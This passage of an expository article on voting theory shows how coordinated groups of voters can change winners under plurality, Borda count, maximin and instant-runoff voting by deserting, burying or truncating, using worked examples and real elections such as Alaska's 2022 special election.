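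*One Person Many Votes* (2008) traces concern about divided majorities losing to a united minority back at least to Borda, in 1781. Under plurality, the natural remedy is for voters to desert their favorite candidate, so it is hard to condemn strategic voting in general. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, notes that sincere voters may feel regret if they learn after an election that they could have changed the result, and that this regret can undermine trust in the result. Goodell's supporters in New York had good reason for such regret. The 13 voters in the 100-voter example would too, but if they had voted strategically, 55 other voters would have regretted the result instead.

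### Whether one voter should desert

The flip condition applies to a group, but a single voter who ranks C > B > A can't make eight other people switch with her. If the other ballots were final and she knew the totals, she would have no reason to vote for B rather than C.

A voter has a reason to choose one candidate over another if the other ballots are still uncertain. Myerson (1999), in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, explains that a rational voter should consider only the close races where a few votes would change the winner. He calls candidates serious contenders if they have a real chance of being in such a race. A vote for anyone else is very unlikely to matter, however much the voter likes them.

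Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, turn this into a calculation with two ingredients. A pivot probability, *p*(XY), is the chance that X and Y are so close at the top that one more vote decides between them. A utility, *u*(X), is a number for how good the voter thinks it would be if X won. For each candidate X, she adds up the following over every rival Y:

*p*(XY) × [*u*(X) − *u*(Y)]

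She then votes for the candidate with the highest total. For a voter choosing between B and C, the totals are:

- A vote for B is worth *p*(AB) × [*u*(B) − *u*(A)] − *p*(BC) × [*u*(C) − *u*(B)].
- A vote for C is worth *p*(AC) × [*u*(C) − *u*(A)] + *p*(BC) × [*u*(C) − *u*(B)].

The minus sign is there because a vote for B might defeat C, whom she likes better.

Suppose a poll gives A 40%, B 32% and C 28%, and she treats these as the chances that each of the other 99 voters will independently vote for A, B or C. Then *p*(AB) is about 2.8%, *p*(AC) about 1.1% and *p*(BC) about 0.3%. A close race for first place is most likely between A and B because they are the two strongest candidates. It is least likely between B and C because A would have to do unusually badly.

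Suppose A is worth 0 to her, B is worth 6 and C is worth 10. A vote for B is worth 0.028 × 6 − 0.003 × 4 = 0.156. A vote for C is worth 0.011 × 10 + 0.003 × 4 = 0.122, so she should vote for B rather than C.

The answer changes if she likes C more, even though C's chances are the same:

| Value she puts on C | Worth of a vote for B | Worth of a vote for C | Better vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.156 | 0.122 | B |
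| 12 | 0.150 | 0.150 | Either |
| 14 | 0.144 | 0.178 | C |

Above 12, deserting is irrational. She would be giving up a small chance of something she values highly for a larger chance of something she values much less. In general, she should desert only if

[*u*(B) − *u*(A)] / [*u*(C) − *u*(A)] > [*p*(AC) + 2*p*(BC)] / [*p*(AB) + 2*p*(BC)].

The left side measures how far up the scale from A to C she places B. The right side depends only on the pivot probabilities, and with these figures it equals 1.7/3.4, or one half. The *p*(BC) terms count twice because moving a vote from C to B takes one from C and adds one to B.

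If C is at least as likely as B to be in a close race with A, the right side is 1 or more, and she should stay with C whatever her utilities. If C has no chance of a close race with anyone, the right side is 0, and she should switch to B even if she only slightly prefers B to A.

Unlike the test for a dominating manipulation, this calculation lets her risk costing C a victory if the odds justify it.

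### How certain the voter is about the totals

With 1,000 voters and the same known percentages, the right side of the inequality falls from one half to well under 1%. Random variation matters less in a larger electorate, so if anyone ties with A, it will almost certainly be B. A vote for C would then make sense only if the voter's preference for C over A were more than a hundred times as strong as their preference for B over A.

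That conclusion assumes that everybody knows the true percentages. Myatt argues that voters in real elections don't. They get different impressions from the people around them and from polls they follow imperfectly, so they can disagree about which challenger is better placed to beat the leader. When a voter is unsure of the candidates' true support, a tie between A and C remains a realistic possibility even in a large electorate, so a strong liking for C can still justify voting for C. A public running tally removes some of this uncertainty because every member sees the same figures, but members still don't know who will change their ballots before the vote closes.

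The pivot probabilities also depend on how voters expect one another to vote. Myerson and Weber define a voting equilibrium as a situation in which people vote according to their preferences and their beliefs about which races are close, and the result confirms those beliefs. If the 13 expect a race between A and B and all abandon C, the totals become 40, 45 and 15, and C is out of contention, as they expected.

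Eggers and Vivyan (2019), in *Who votes more strategically?*, use the same reasoning to measure how much a voter stands to gain by deserting her favourite. Their tactical voting incentive is the expected utility of the best insincere vote minus that of a sincere vote. For the voter who values C at 10, it is 0.156 − 0.122 = 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 10. They allow that she might not follow this incentive, either because she gets some benefit from voting for her favourite whatever the result or because she misjudges the incentive.

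This incentive is so small that she will stay with C if supporting C openly is worth even 0.05 to her, although her preferences and the odds favour voting for B. It is small because her vote alone will probably change nothing. If she and the other 12 could be sure of moving together while everyone else voted as in the 40–32–28 split, B would certainly replace A, and she would gain the full 6.

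## Changing the winner with ranked ballots

Under plurality, B's 32 supporters could not help B further, because B already had their only vote. A ranked ballot also lets them move A down, and the counting rule determines whether that helps B. Every calculation here assumes that only the group changes its ballots and everyone else votes sincerely.

### Burying A under the Borda count

Under the Borda count, a voter helps the challenger most by ranking the challenger first and the leader last. For the 32 voters who rank B > A > C, that means voting B > C > A. Each of these ballots moves one point from A to C, while B still gets 2 points. A leads B by 127 points to 117, so ten such ballots produce a tie, which A wins by alphabetical order. An eleventh elects B.

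| Ballots changed to B > C > A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 127 | 117 | 56 |
| 10 | 117 | 117 | 66 |
| 11 | 116 | 117 | 67 |
| 32 | 95 | 117 | 88 |

The 13 voters who rank C > B > A can also help by voting B > C > A instead, which adds a point to B. Eleven of them could elect B by 128 to 127 without any of B's own supporters changing their ballots. Each voter in either group who switches closes the gap by one point, so any 11 of the 45 voters who prefer B to A are enough.

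With more candidates, each ballot can do more. If there are *m* candidates, a ballot with B first and A last gives B *m* − 1 more points than A. A sincere ballot that ranks B above A already gives B some advantage, namely the number of places *d* by which B is higher. The gain from switching is therefore

(*m* − 1) − *d*.

Voters who sincerely rank B immediately above A gain the most, at *m* − 2 points each, which is 1 point with three candidates and 3 points with five. Overcoming a 10-point gap takes 11 such voters with three candidates but only four with five. Voters who sincerely rank B first and A last gain nothing, because their ballots already give B the largest possible advantage over A.

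When voters bury A, the points A loses go to other candidates. With three candidates they all go to C, so too much burying could elect C. That can't happen here, because B leads C by 61 points and only 32 voters can bury A. With more candidates, moving A from second place to last raises every candidate in between by one place, and the group may have to vary its ballots to keep all their totals below B's. Green-Armytage's program to test for this puts the challenger first on all the group's ballots, followed by any candidates too far behind to catch up. It then shares out the last places, one voter at a time, among the candidates who still threaten the challenger.

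Under the Borda count, a minority can defeat a candidate whom a majority ranks first. Suppose 51 voters rank A > B > C and 49 rank B > A > C. A wins by 151 points to 149. If three of the 49 vote B > C > A instead, A falls to 148 and B wins. Under plurality, IRV or maximin, the 49 could not stop A from winning.

### Burying A under maximin

Under maximin, A's score of 55 and B's score of 45 both come from the comparison between A and B. The 45 voters who prefer B already count for B in that comparison, so they can't improve it. But they can lower A's support over C, which is 72, by ranking C above A. If it falls below 45, A's score will be lower than B's.

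Of the 32 voters who rank B > A > C, 28 have to vote B > C > A to achieve this. A's support over C then falls to 72 − 28 = 44:

| Comparison | Sincere ballots | After 28 voters bury A |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55–45 | 55–45 |
| B against C | 72–28 | 72–28 |
| C against A | 28–72 | 56–44 |

On these ballots, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The cycle is false, because A beats both rivals in the voters' real preferences, but nobody could tell that from the ballots. B wins because its lowest vote count in any comparison is 45, against 44 for A and 28 for C. With only 27 buriers, A and B would tie at 45 and A would win.

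So B needs 28 insincere ballots under maximin and 11 under the Borda count, although A's lead is 10 under both. The gap between the maximin scores is a poor guide to how safe A is, because burying lowers A's support over C, which isn't used to calculate the gap. A group that sees only the scores of 55, 45 and 28 can't calculate how many buriers it needs without also knowing A's support over C.

The 13 voters who rank C > B > A can't make B win this time. If they all move B above C, B's support over C rises from 72 to 85, but B's weakest figure is still 45. Green-Armytage proves that deserting never works under a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, as long as there is one on the sincere ballots. Voters who desert to B already ranked B above A, so A still wins every comparison.

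Durand gives a condition under which burying can't succeed either. A is safe from a group that wants B if more voters prefer A to both B and C than prefer B to A. The voters who prefer A to both rivals won't join the group, so A's support over C can't fall below their number. Durand calls A a pair-safe Condorcet winner if the same holds for every challenger and every other candidate the group might use against A. In the 100-voter example, 40 voters prefer A to both rivals and 45 prefer B to A, so A isn't pair-safe.

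With three candidates, the voters who prefer A to both rivals are those who rank A first, so the condition compares the same two numbers as the plurality test, *a* and *N*. If *a* is greater than *N* for each challenger, no group can unseat A under either rule.

A leader who isn't pair-safe may still be safe, as Durand shows with 11 voters:

| Number of voters | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 5 | B > A > C |
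| 4 | A > C > B |
| 2 | C > A > B |

A wins under maximin with a score of 6. Five voters prefer B to A and only four rank A first, so A isn't pair-safe. If all five of B's supporters bury A, A's support over C drops from 9 to 4, which is below B's score of 5. But seven voters now rank C above A and six rank C above B, so C wins, and C is the actual last choice of everyone who buried A. Burying A works among the 100 voters because B beats C by 72 to 28, which keeps C's score at 28 however many voters bury A.

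False cycles can also benefit voters under rules other than maximin. *Tactical voting*, an article in the online voting encyclopedia Electowiki, reports a result by Sirin Botan and colleagues about rules that elect the Condorcet winner and use only head-to-head results. Any such rule sometimes rewards voters for creating a cycle where none exists, unless it declares a tie whenever there is no Condorcet winner.

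### Why no group can unseat A under IRV

Burying has no effect under IRV because a ballot's lower rankings count only after its higher choices are eliminated. Electowiki divides this immunity into two properties: adding lower-ranked candidates to a ballot never hurts the higher-ranked ones ("later-no-harm") and never helps them ("later-no-help"). A rule with only one of these properties can still reward burying.

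The same logic limits what candidates can gain from endorsements. Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson (2024), in *Optimal Strategies in Ranked Choice Voting*, prove that candidates can't improve their own result by persuading their supporters to reorder the names below theirs. If two candidates endorse each other, only the one who stays in the count longer can benefit.

A group also can't change the result of a given last round. If the last round is between A and B, each ballot already counts for whichever of the two its voter prefers, so A wins by 55 to 45. The group can change the winner only by getting A eliminated earlier.

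Among the 100 voters, that is impossible. The 40 voters who like A best have no reason to join any group against A, so A has at least 40 votes in the first round. For A to finish last, B and C would each need at least 40 votes too, which would take at least 120 voters. A therefore reaches the last round whatever the group does, and then beats B with at least 55 votes or C with at least 72.

Green-Armytage proves that this argument works for any Condorcet winner whom more than a third of voters rank first. A candidate with more than a third of the votes can't be last while at least three candidates remain.

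Durand extends it to leaders with fewer first places. For every set of two or more candidates that includes the leader, more than 1/*k* of voters must rank the leader first once everyone outside the set is struck off the ballots, where *k* is the number of candidates in the set. A candidate who meets this condition is a super Condorcet winner. With four candidates, for example, the leader needs more than a quarter of first places among all four, more than a third in every set of three, and more than half against each rival.

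The proof follows the count round by round:

1. Suppose a group wants to elect D instead of the leader. The leader must then go out in some round in which D is still standing.
2. Let *k* be the number of candidates left in that round. With sincere ballots, more than 1/*k* of all voters would have the leader on top.
3. All of those voters prefer the leader to D, so none of them is in the group, and the leader still has their votes.
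4. The average candidate in that round has at most 1/*k* of the votes. The leader has more than the average and so can't be last.

A super Condorcet winner therefore wins under IRV, and no group can change that. Durand found one in 94% of elections in a dataset from Netflix and 96% in a dataset from FairVote, an American organisation that promotes ranked-choice voting. A leader who isn't a super Condorcet winner may still be safe, but at least 98% of the elections in which no group could manipulate IRV had a super Condorcet winner.

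In the 100-voter example, A is a super Condorcet winner but not a pair-safe one, so B's supporters can unseat A under maximin but not under IRV.

### Deserting under IRV

IRV is vulnerable when a candidate with broad support has too few first places to survive the early rounds. Suppose that 100 voters are choosing among R, M and L, who stand on the right, in the middle and on the left:

| Number of voters | Order of preference |
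|---|---|
| 37 | R > M > L |
| 34 | L > M > R |
| 15 | M > L > R |
| 14 | M > R > L |

M is the Condorcet winner, beating R 63 to 37 and L 66 to 34. But M has the fewest first-choice votes, with 29 against 37 for R and 34 for L, so M is eliminated first. Then 15 of M's ballots go to L and 14 to R, and R wins 51 to 49.

L's supporters like R least, and they can prevent this. If three of them put M first, M has 32 votes and L has 31, so L is eliminated instead. L's 31 ballots then pass to M, who beats R by 63 to 37. If only two switched, L would still lead M by 32 to 31, and M would be eliminated.

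| | R | M | L | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere first places | 37 | 29 | 34 | R beats L, 51–49 |
| After three voters desert L for M | 37 | 32 | 31 | M beats R, 63–37 |

The margin that matters for L's supporters is the five votes between M and L in the first round. Each supporter who deserts L for M takes a vote from L and gives one to M, which narrows that gap by two. The tally could easily mislead them, because the closest margin is the two votes between R and L in the last round. They can't close that margin, since everyone who prefers L to R already counts for L at that stage.

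Unlike the flip from A to B, this one gives a majority the candidate they prefer. In general, if the IRV winner would lose head to head to another candidate, the majority who prefer the other candidate can elect that candidate by all ranking them first. IRV is therefore manipulable whenever its winner isn't the Condorcet winner.

Something very similar happened in Alaska in August 2022, in a special election for the state's seat in the US House of Representatives. *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) gives these first-place totals, from ballot counts that Graham-Squire and colleagues compiled:

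| Candidate | First places | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Peltola (Democrat) | 75,799 | 40.19% |
| Sarah Palin (Republican) | 58,973 | 31.27% |
| Nick Begich (Republican) | 53,810 | 28.53% |

Begich was eliminated first, and Peltola beat Palin in the last round by about three percentage points. Yet *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) recounts that, on the ballots cast, majorities preferred Begich to each of the others. Begich had 5,163 fewer first-place votes than Palin. If 2,582 voters who ranked Palin > Begich > Peltola (about 4% of Palin's supporters) had put Begich first, Palin would have been eliminated and Begich would have won.

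They could also have helped themselves by not voting. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) calculates that Begich would have won if 6,000 of these voters had abstained. It describes the contest as the first documented American ranked-choice election in which a group of voters would have done better by staying home.

A single ballot can have a large effect under IRV because eliminating a candidate moves a whole block of votes at once. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) measures this as the number of extra copies of a voter's sincere ballot needed to achieve as much as one insincere ballot. In an example with four candidates, two extra copies are enough under the Borda count. Under IRV, with 101 voters, it would take at least 24.

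### Lending votes to a weak finalist

Under the Borda count and maximin, the basic strategy is to rank the challenger first and the leader last. Green-Armytage tested this strategy using two random models and a set of American survey data. On average, it worked in 97% of manipulable elections under the Borda count and 96% under maximin, but only 67% under IRV. Green-Armytage suggests that many of the remaining IRV cases need a tactic called push-over, in which some of the challenger's supporters vote for a weaker candidate, who then knocks out the leader and loses to the challenger in the last round.

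The 2020 election for District 7 of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors shows how this could work. Deshpande and colleagues report that, among the last three candidates, Engardio was ranked first on 14,119 ballots, Melgar on 11,652 and Nguyen on 10,855. Nguyen was eliminated, and Melgar then beat Engardio by 18,561 to 16,370. If Melgar had been eliminated instead, Engardio would have beaten Nguyen by 18,169 to 16,563.

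Engardio would have needed 2,192 more first places to win directly. But 798 more for Nguyen would have put Melgar last and elected Engardio. These figures are for new ballots. If Engardio's existing supporters had lent their votes to Nguyen, the number would have had to fall in a very narrow range:

- With fewer than 798 lent votes, Nguyen still goes out first and Melgar wins.
- With 798 to 802, Melgar goes out and Engardio beats Nguyen.
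- With 803, Engardio and Nguyen tie in the last round, and with more than that Nguyen wins.

The range is so narrow because the lent votes stay with Nguyen in the last round. Each one moves a vote from Engardio to Nguyen, which cuts Engardio's lead of 1,606 by two. With more than 14,000 supporters and only five numbers of lent votes that would work, a small miscount or a few people changing their minds could make the plan fail.

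Morton (2025), in *The Australian Vote*, works out when this tactic is possible with three candidates and complete ballots. The lent votes must lift the weak candidate above the leader without dropping the challenger below the leader. The number lent must therefore lie between *a* − *c* and *b* − *a*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are the first-place votes for the leader, the challenger and the weak candidate. The challenger must then beat the weak candidate, which depends on where the leader's ballots go.

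The leader must therefore have between a quarter and a third of first-place votes, and the challenger more than a third. Melgar had 32% and Engardio 39%. Melgar was also the Condorcet winner among the three, so a slightly larger first-place share would have ruled out the tactic. In the 100-voter example, A's 40% rules it out for B's supporters.

Deshpande and colleagues also analyzed a poll about the 2024 Republican presidential primary. FairVote and the polling firm WPA Intelligence had asked 801 people in September 2023 to rank 13 candidates. Under IRV, Donald Trump finished first and Nikki Haley second. The researchers calculated the fewest additional ballots needed to improve each candidate's position.

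To beat Trump, all the leading candidates did best by adding first places for themselves. Ron DeSantis, who was closest to winning, needed 12.87% more ballots. Boosting a rival was the cheapest route only to a lesser goal, finishing in the top two:

| Candidate | Cheapest route to the top two | Using only their own first places |
|---|---|---|
| Vivek Ramaswamy | 1.25%, all for Chris Christie | 4.25% |
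| Ron DeSantis | 2% for Christie and 0.87% for himself | 6.63% |

Christie was useful to them because many of his supporters ranked Haley second. If he was eliminated before her, his votes helped her stay ahead. Extra votes for Christie could get Haley eliminated first. Fewer of her supporters ranked him second, so he gained less from her elimination and was then eliminated himself.

These strategies depend on the poll being exactly right. To test them, Deshpande and colleagues drew random samples from the 801 answers and applied the same strategies to each. Ramaswamy's strategy raised his chance of reaching the top two from 24% to 39%, but Haley still got there more often. DeSantis's strategy raised his own chance from 5% to 20%, but it also raised Ramaswamy's from 24% to 38%, so it would have helped Ramaswamy almost as much as DeSantis. When a candidate is unsure of the totals, the only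 additional ballots guaranteed not to backfire are those that rank that candidate first.

Candidates seldom gain much from boosting a rival in real elections. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026), a follow-up to the primary study, examined 106 single-winner IRV contests: 54 in New York City's 2021 primaries and 52 in Alaska in 2024. When the additional ballots amounted to less than 20% of the votes cast, boosting a rival never reduced the number needed to win. With larger additions, it did so for at least one candidate in 11 of the New York contests. In District 23, for example, one candidate needed 27.0% more ballots if all of them ranked that candidate first, but 20.3% if some went to a rival.

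That is good evidence against a routine danger from push-over, though push-over can take as little as 2% more ballots, as in San Francisco's District 7, which wasn't in the sample. The study counts new ballots, whereas people watching an interim tally can usually change only their own. Lending existing votes leaves even less room for error, as the San Francisco figures show.

### The same rules with different voters

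In the 100-voter example, IRV is the only one of the four rules under which A is safe. The R, M and L example gives almost the opposite result:

| Rule | A, B and C | R, M and L |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A wins; 9 deserters can elect B | R wins; 4 deserters can elect L |
| Borda count | A wins; 11 voters can elect B | M wins; no group can change this |
| Maximin | A wins; 28 buriers can elect B | M wins; no group can change this |
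| IRV | A wins; no group can change this | R wins; 3 deserters can elect M |

Under the Borda count, M has 129 points, R has 88 and L has 83. Only the 37 voters who rank R first prefer R to M. If they all bury M by ranking M last, M still has 92 points to R's 88, and L, whom they like least, rises to 120 and wins. L's 34 supporters can't elect L either, because burying M only lowers M to 95, which is still above L's 83.

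Under maximin, R's score (its lowest support in any head-to-head contest) is 37 and L's is 34, both against M. R's supporters can cut M's support over L from 66 to 29 by ranking M below L, but this raises L's score to 49 and L wins. Likewise, if all of L's supporters rank M below R, R wins.

One example is therefore not enough to rank the rules. IRV does well in the 100-voter example because A has many first-place votes. Burying works there under the Borda count and maximin because C is too weak to win even when B's supporters move C up. In the other example, M has few first-place votes, and both rivals are strong enough to make burying backfire.

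Durand gives a more extreme case with nine voters and five candidates. One voter ranks A first. The other eight rank A second, and each of the other four candidates is the first choice of two of them. A beats every rival by 7 to 2, and no group can unseat A under any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner. Under IRV, A has the fewest first-choice votes and is eliminated in the first round. Whoever wins, the seven voters who prefer A to that winner could have elected A by all ranking A first.

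## Leaving candidates off the ballot

If short ballots are valid, B's supporters in the 100-voter example can list only B instead of burying A beneath C. Under the Borda count, whether this helps B depends on how many points unlisted candidates get.

### Scoring the missing names

The effect is easiest to see if first, second and last place earn 3, 2 and 1 points instead of 2, 1 and 0. When every ballot is complete, the new scale adds one point per voter to every candidate's total. A then has 227 points, B 217 and C 156, so A still leads B by 10.

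Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, compare three conventions for short ballots:

- **Untreated Borda count:** listed candidates get the same points as on a complete ballot, and unlisted candidates get nothing.
- **Averaged Borda count:** listed candidates get their usual points, and unlisted candidates share the leftover points equally.
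- **Modified Borda count:** a ballot with *k* names gives *k* points to the first, *k* − 1 to the second and so on down to 1. Unlisted candidates get nothing.

Fox and Bruyns take the untreated and modified counts from a 2013 paper by Emerson and credit the averaged count to a 1997 book by Michael Dummett.

A sincere B > A > C ballot gives A 2 points, B 3 and C 1. A ballot that lists only B has these effects instead:

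| Convention | Points for A, B and C | Effect on A's lead over B | Such ballots needed to elect B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0, 3, 0 | Falls by 2 | 6 |
| Averaged | 1½, 3, 1½ | Falls by ½ | 21 |
| Modified | 0, 1, 0 | None | No number is enough |

Six ballots listing only B elect B under the untreated count, by 217 to 215. Under the averaged count, 21 such ballots elect B by 217 to 216½. Under the modified count, each such ballot lowers A's and B's totals by two points each. If all 32 of B's supporters list only B, A still wins by 163 to 153.

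Burying takes 11 ballots under all three conventions because those ballots rank every candidate. B's supporters therefore do better by truncating under the untreated count and by burying under the other two.

The scale also matters when some ballots leave candidates off. *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2-1-0 scale and gives unlisted candidates no points. A B-only ballot then takes one point from A, so B needs 11 such ballots. On the 3-2-1 scale it takes two, because an unlisted candidate does worse than one ranked last.

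The 13 voters who rank C > B > A can help B by leaving A off their ballots. This doesn't misstate their preferences, because the ballots still imply the same order. If 11 of them do it, A loses 11 points and B wins 217 to 216. Woodall (1994), in *Properties of Preferential Election Rules*, notes that most rules treat a ballot with one name missing as if it were complete, but that some may not.

Blank rankings can make a Borda count elect the candidate with fewer first places, even when only two stand. In a 2018 council election in San Leandro, California, Aguilar beat Thomas by 11,902 first places to 11,358, but more of Thomas's supporters left the second place blank (4,936 against 4,332). Fox and Bruyns calculate that Thomas would have won an untreated Borda count, with 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, by 30,286 points to 30,226. If a first place had scored 1 and a second 0,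 the blanks would have made no difference.

### What the modified count does and doesn't prevent

Under the modified count, a voter can't help a candidate by cutting names from the bottom of a ballot. Removing the last name takes one point from every candidate on the ballot, including the one removed. Candidates already off the ballot lose nothing, so only they can gain relative to the others. Fox and Bruyns cite a 2022 paper by Kamwa for the general result.

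Voters can still change the winner by leaving off a candidate who isn't their last choice. If 11 of B's supporters write B > C and leave A off, each ballot gives B 2 points, C 1 and A none. Compared with a sincere ballot, each one gives B one point less and A two points less, so B wins by 206 to 205. This amounts to burying A, since the ballot places C above A.

Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, gives a similar case with seven voters and the same scoring. Three of them rank *a* > *b* > *c* > *d*, and *c* wins with 20 points to 19 each for *a* and *b*. If those three leave *c* off and write *a* > *b* > *d*, *c* falls to 14 points while *a* and *b* tie on 16.

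The modified count also gives short ballots less weight. With five candidates, a complete ballot gives out 15 points, but a ballot with three names gives out only 6. That shorter ballot would give out 12 points under the untreated count and all 15 under the averaged count. Fox and Bruyns object to the inequality and prefer the averaged count. They note that more than a tenth of the elections they studied had over eight candidates, which is a lot for any voter to rank.

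### If both sides name one candidate

Suppose all 32 of B's supporters list only B, and all 40 of A's list only A. C's supporters still submit complete ballots.

| Convention | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 163 | 137 | 84 | A |
| Averaged | 211 | 197 | 192 | A |
| Modified | 83 | 73 | 84 | C |

Under the untreated count, A wins by more than before, because A has more supporters to withhold points from B. C drops from 156 points to 84. If each side buries the other's candidate instead, C wins.

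If C's supporters also list only C, the totals become 120, 96 and 84, which are three times the plurality votes. The untreated count rewards people for naming only one candidate, and if enough of them do so, it turns into plurality. Emerson warned of this outcome, according to Fox and Bruyns.

Under the averaged count, C gains half a point from each short ballot, 36 points in all, and finishes only five points behind B.

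Under the modified count, C wins by one point, although 72 of the 100 voters rank C last. A ballot that lists only A gives A one point, while a complete ballot from a C supporter gives C three. The result would be the same if A's and B's supporters had listed only one name because they were in a hurry.

### Rescoring American elections

Fox and Bruyns applied these conventions to the ballots from 421 American ranked-choice elections held between 2004 and 2023. For each election, they checked whether a losing candidate could have won if some of that candidate's supporters had ranked fewer candidates, and whether one could have won if other candidates' supporters had switched to that candidate.

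| Convention | Elections that short ballots could change | Elections that deserting could change |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 46.6% | 10.0% |
| Averaged | 22.3% | 13.8% |
| Modified | None | 20.4% |

The modified count thus removes one kind of opportunity but has twice as many of the other kind as the untreated count. Fox and Bruyns suggest this is because it distributes fewer points, so deserters have smaller margins to overcome.

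These figures measure opportunities available to a group that knows every ballot and can coordinate. The voters also filled in their ballots for a different counting rule and might have ranked candidates differently under a Borda count. Some of the 46.6% comes from two-candidate races like San Leandro's, where the 3-2-1 style of scale creates the opportunity.

In the Alaska special election of August 2022, Begich would have won under all three conventions, but whether Peltola's supporters could have changed that by listing only her depends on the convention. Under the untreated count, Begich would have led Peltola by 46,072 points, and each voter who ranked Peltola > Begich could have cut that lead by two points by listing only Peltola. Electing her would have taken 23,037 such voters, about half of those available. Under the averaged count, the lead would have been only 24,723½ points, but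 each short ballot would have cut it by just half a point. Peltola would have needed 49,448 short ballots, and only 47,407 voters had ranked Peltola > Begich > Palin.

Averaging doesn't always protect the leader. In a 2022 race for Alaska's state legislature, Flora would have led Vance by 92½ points under the averaged count. If 186 of the 735 voters who ranked Vance > Flora > Bryant had listed only Vance, Vance would have won.

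### Later-no-harm and later-no-help

The two properties that make burying useless under IRV, later-no-harm and later-no-help, also determine when a voter gains by leaving candidates off the ballot. *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules* (Woodall, 1997) defines later-no-harm to mean that adding a lower preference never reduces a listed candidate's chance of winning, and later-no-help to mean that it never increases that chance.

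Voters may gain by listing fewer candidates if adding names can harm a candidate they have already listed. If adding names can help that candidate, voters may instead gain by padding their ballots with weak candidates, which is a form of burying.

| Rule | Can extra names harm a listed candidate? | Can they help one? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | No |
| IRV | No | No |
| Untreated Borda count | Yes | No |
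| Averaged Borda count | Yes | Yes |
| Modified Borda count | No | Yes |

Woodall proved that if short ballots are allowed, no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can satisfy either property. The proof for later-no-harm starts from 15 ballots like these:

| Number of voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 3 | A |
| 2 | A > C > B |
| 3 | B |
| 2 | B > A > C |
| 3 | C |
| 2 | C > B > A |

The three candidates are in the same position, so the rule has to break the tie. Suppose it picks A. If the three voters who listed only A add B and then C, B beats C by 8 to 7 and beats A by 7 to 5. B is then the Condorcet winner and the rule must elect B, so these voters have made their favourite lose by completing their ballots. If the tie-break favours B or C, the same argument applies to that candidate's supporters.

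People disagree about how much this matters. Woodall concluded that always electing the Condorcet winner isn't desirable when voters can submit short ballots. Supporters of IRV usually consider the two properties very important because they let voters add names without worrying about the effect on a favourite. Dummett called this feature "quite unreasonable" in a letter that Woodall quotes.

The example with R, M and L shows a drawback of the two properties, because IRV eliminates M, the Condorcet winner. If the counters looked at second choices early enough to save M, a voter's second choice could help defeat their first choice.

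### What omissions can change under IRV

Because IRV satisfies both properties, leaving names off the end of a ballot can't help or hurt any candidate who stays on it. If B's 32 supporters list only B, A still wins the last round 55 to 45.

Omissions can, however, change which of the omitted candidates wins. Of C's 28 supporters, 15 prefer A to B. C is eliminated whether or not they list anyone else, but if 11 of them list only C, their ballots don't count in the last round. A's total in that round falls from 55 to 44, and B, the candidate those 11 voters like least, wins with 45.

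Woodall shows that a ballot that leaves candidates off has the same effect as one split evenly among all the ways of completing it. Once C is eliminated, a ballot listing only C is equivalent to half a vote for A and half a vote for B, so it doesn't change the gap between them.

Sometimes voters get a better result by listing only some of their preferences. This is the truncation paradox, which Felsenthal traces to papers by Steven Brams in 1982 and by Peter Fishburn and Brams in 1983. Felsenthal illustrates it for IRV with an example from Hannu Nurmi, relabelled here:

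| Number of voters | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 33 | W > X > Y > Z |
| 29 | X > W > Y > Z |
| 24 | Y > X > W > Z |
| 17 | Z > Y > X > W |

If everyone submits a complete ballot, the count goes like this:

1. Z has the fewest first places and goes out. Z's 17 ballots pass to Y, who now has 41 votes to W's 33 and X's 29.
2. X goes out, and X's ballots pass to W.
3. W beats Y by 62 to 41.

If Z's 17 supporters all list only Z, their ballots no longer transfer to Y, who is eliminated in the second round with 24 votes. Y's ballots then go to X, who beats W by 53 to 33. Z's supporters gain by hiding their second choice, because W is their last choice. The result is the same if only 13 of them list Z alone, because Y then has 28 votes in the second round to X's 29.

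Z loses either way, as later-no-harm and later-no-help require. The short ballots change which of Y and X is eliminated first. Z's supporters need to know that Y would lose to W in the last round and that X would beat W, which they can't learn from the first-place totals alone.

The no-show paradox is an extreme version of the truncation paradox in which voters do better by staying home, as some of Palin's supporters would have in Alaska.

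### Different versions of maximin

Maximin can score a candidate in each head-to-head comparison by the votes for that candidate or by the margin. Both methods pick the same winner when every ballot ranks all the candidates, but they can pick different winners when some ballots leave candidates off.

Suppose all 32 of B's supporters list only B. They no longer express a preference between A and C, so A's support over C falls from 72 to 40, while C's support over A stays at 28.

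| Comparison | Complete sincere ballots | B's supporters list only B |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55–45 | 55–45 |
| A against C | 72–28 | 40–28 |
| B against C | 72–28 | 72–28 |

By margins, A still beats B by 10 and C by 12, so A is the Condorcet winner on these ballots. A wins however many of B's supporters truncate. Burying works where truncating fails because each buried ballot changes the margin between A and C by twice as much. A ballot that ranks C above A takes a vote from A and gives one to C, while a ballot that lists only B takes the vote from A but gives C nothing.

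A also stays in first place under Green-Armytage's minimax, because the largest vote against A is still B's 45, compared with 55 against B and 72 against C.

If the counters compare support instead, B wins, because A's lowest support is now 40, below B's 45. Even 28 short ballots are enough, because they reduce A's support over C to 44. Burying A would take the same number of ballots, but truncating doesn't create a false cycle. A loses despite beating both rivals on the ballots.

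According to Woodall, maximin counted by support satisfies later-no-help but not later-no-harm, and it may not elect the Condorcet winner when some voters leave candidates off their ballots. A group that knows only that the count uses "maximin" can't tell whether leaving A off will work.

### How common short ballots are

Many voters name only one candidate even when they could rank more. The ballot counts that Fox and Bruyns published for five elections give these figures:

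| Election | Candidates | Ballots | Ballots with one name |
|---|---|---|---|
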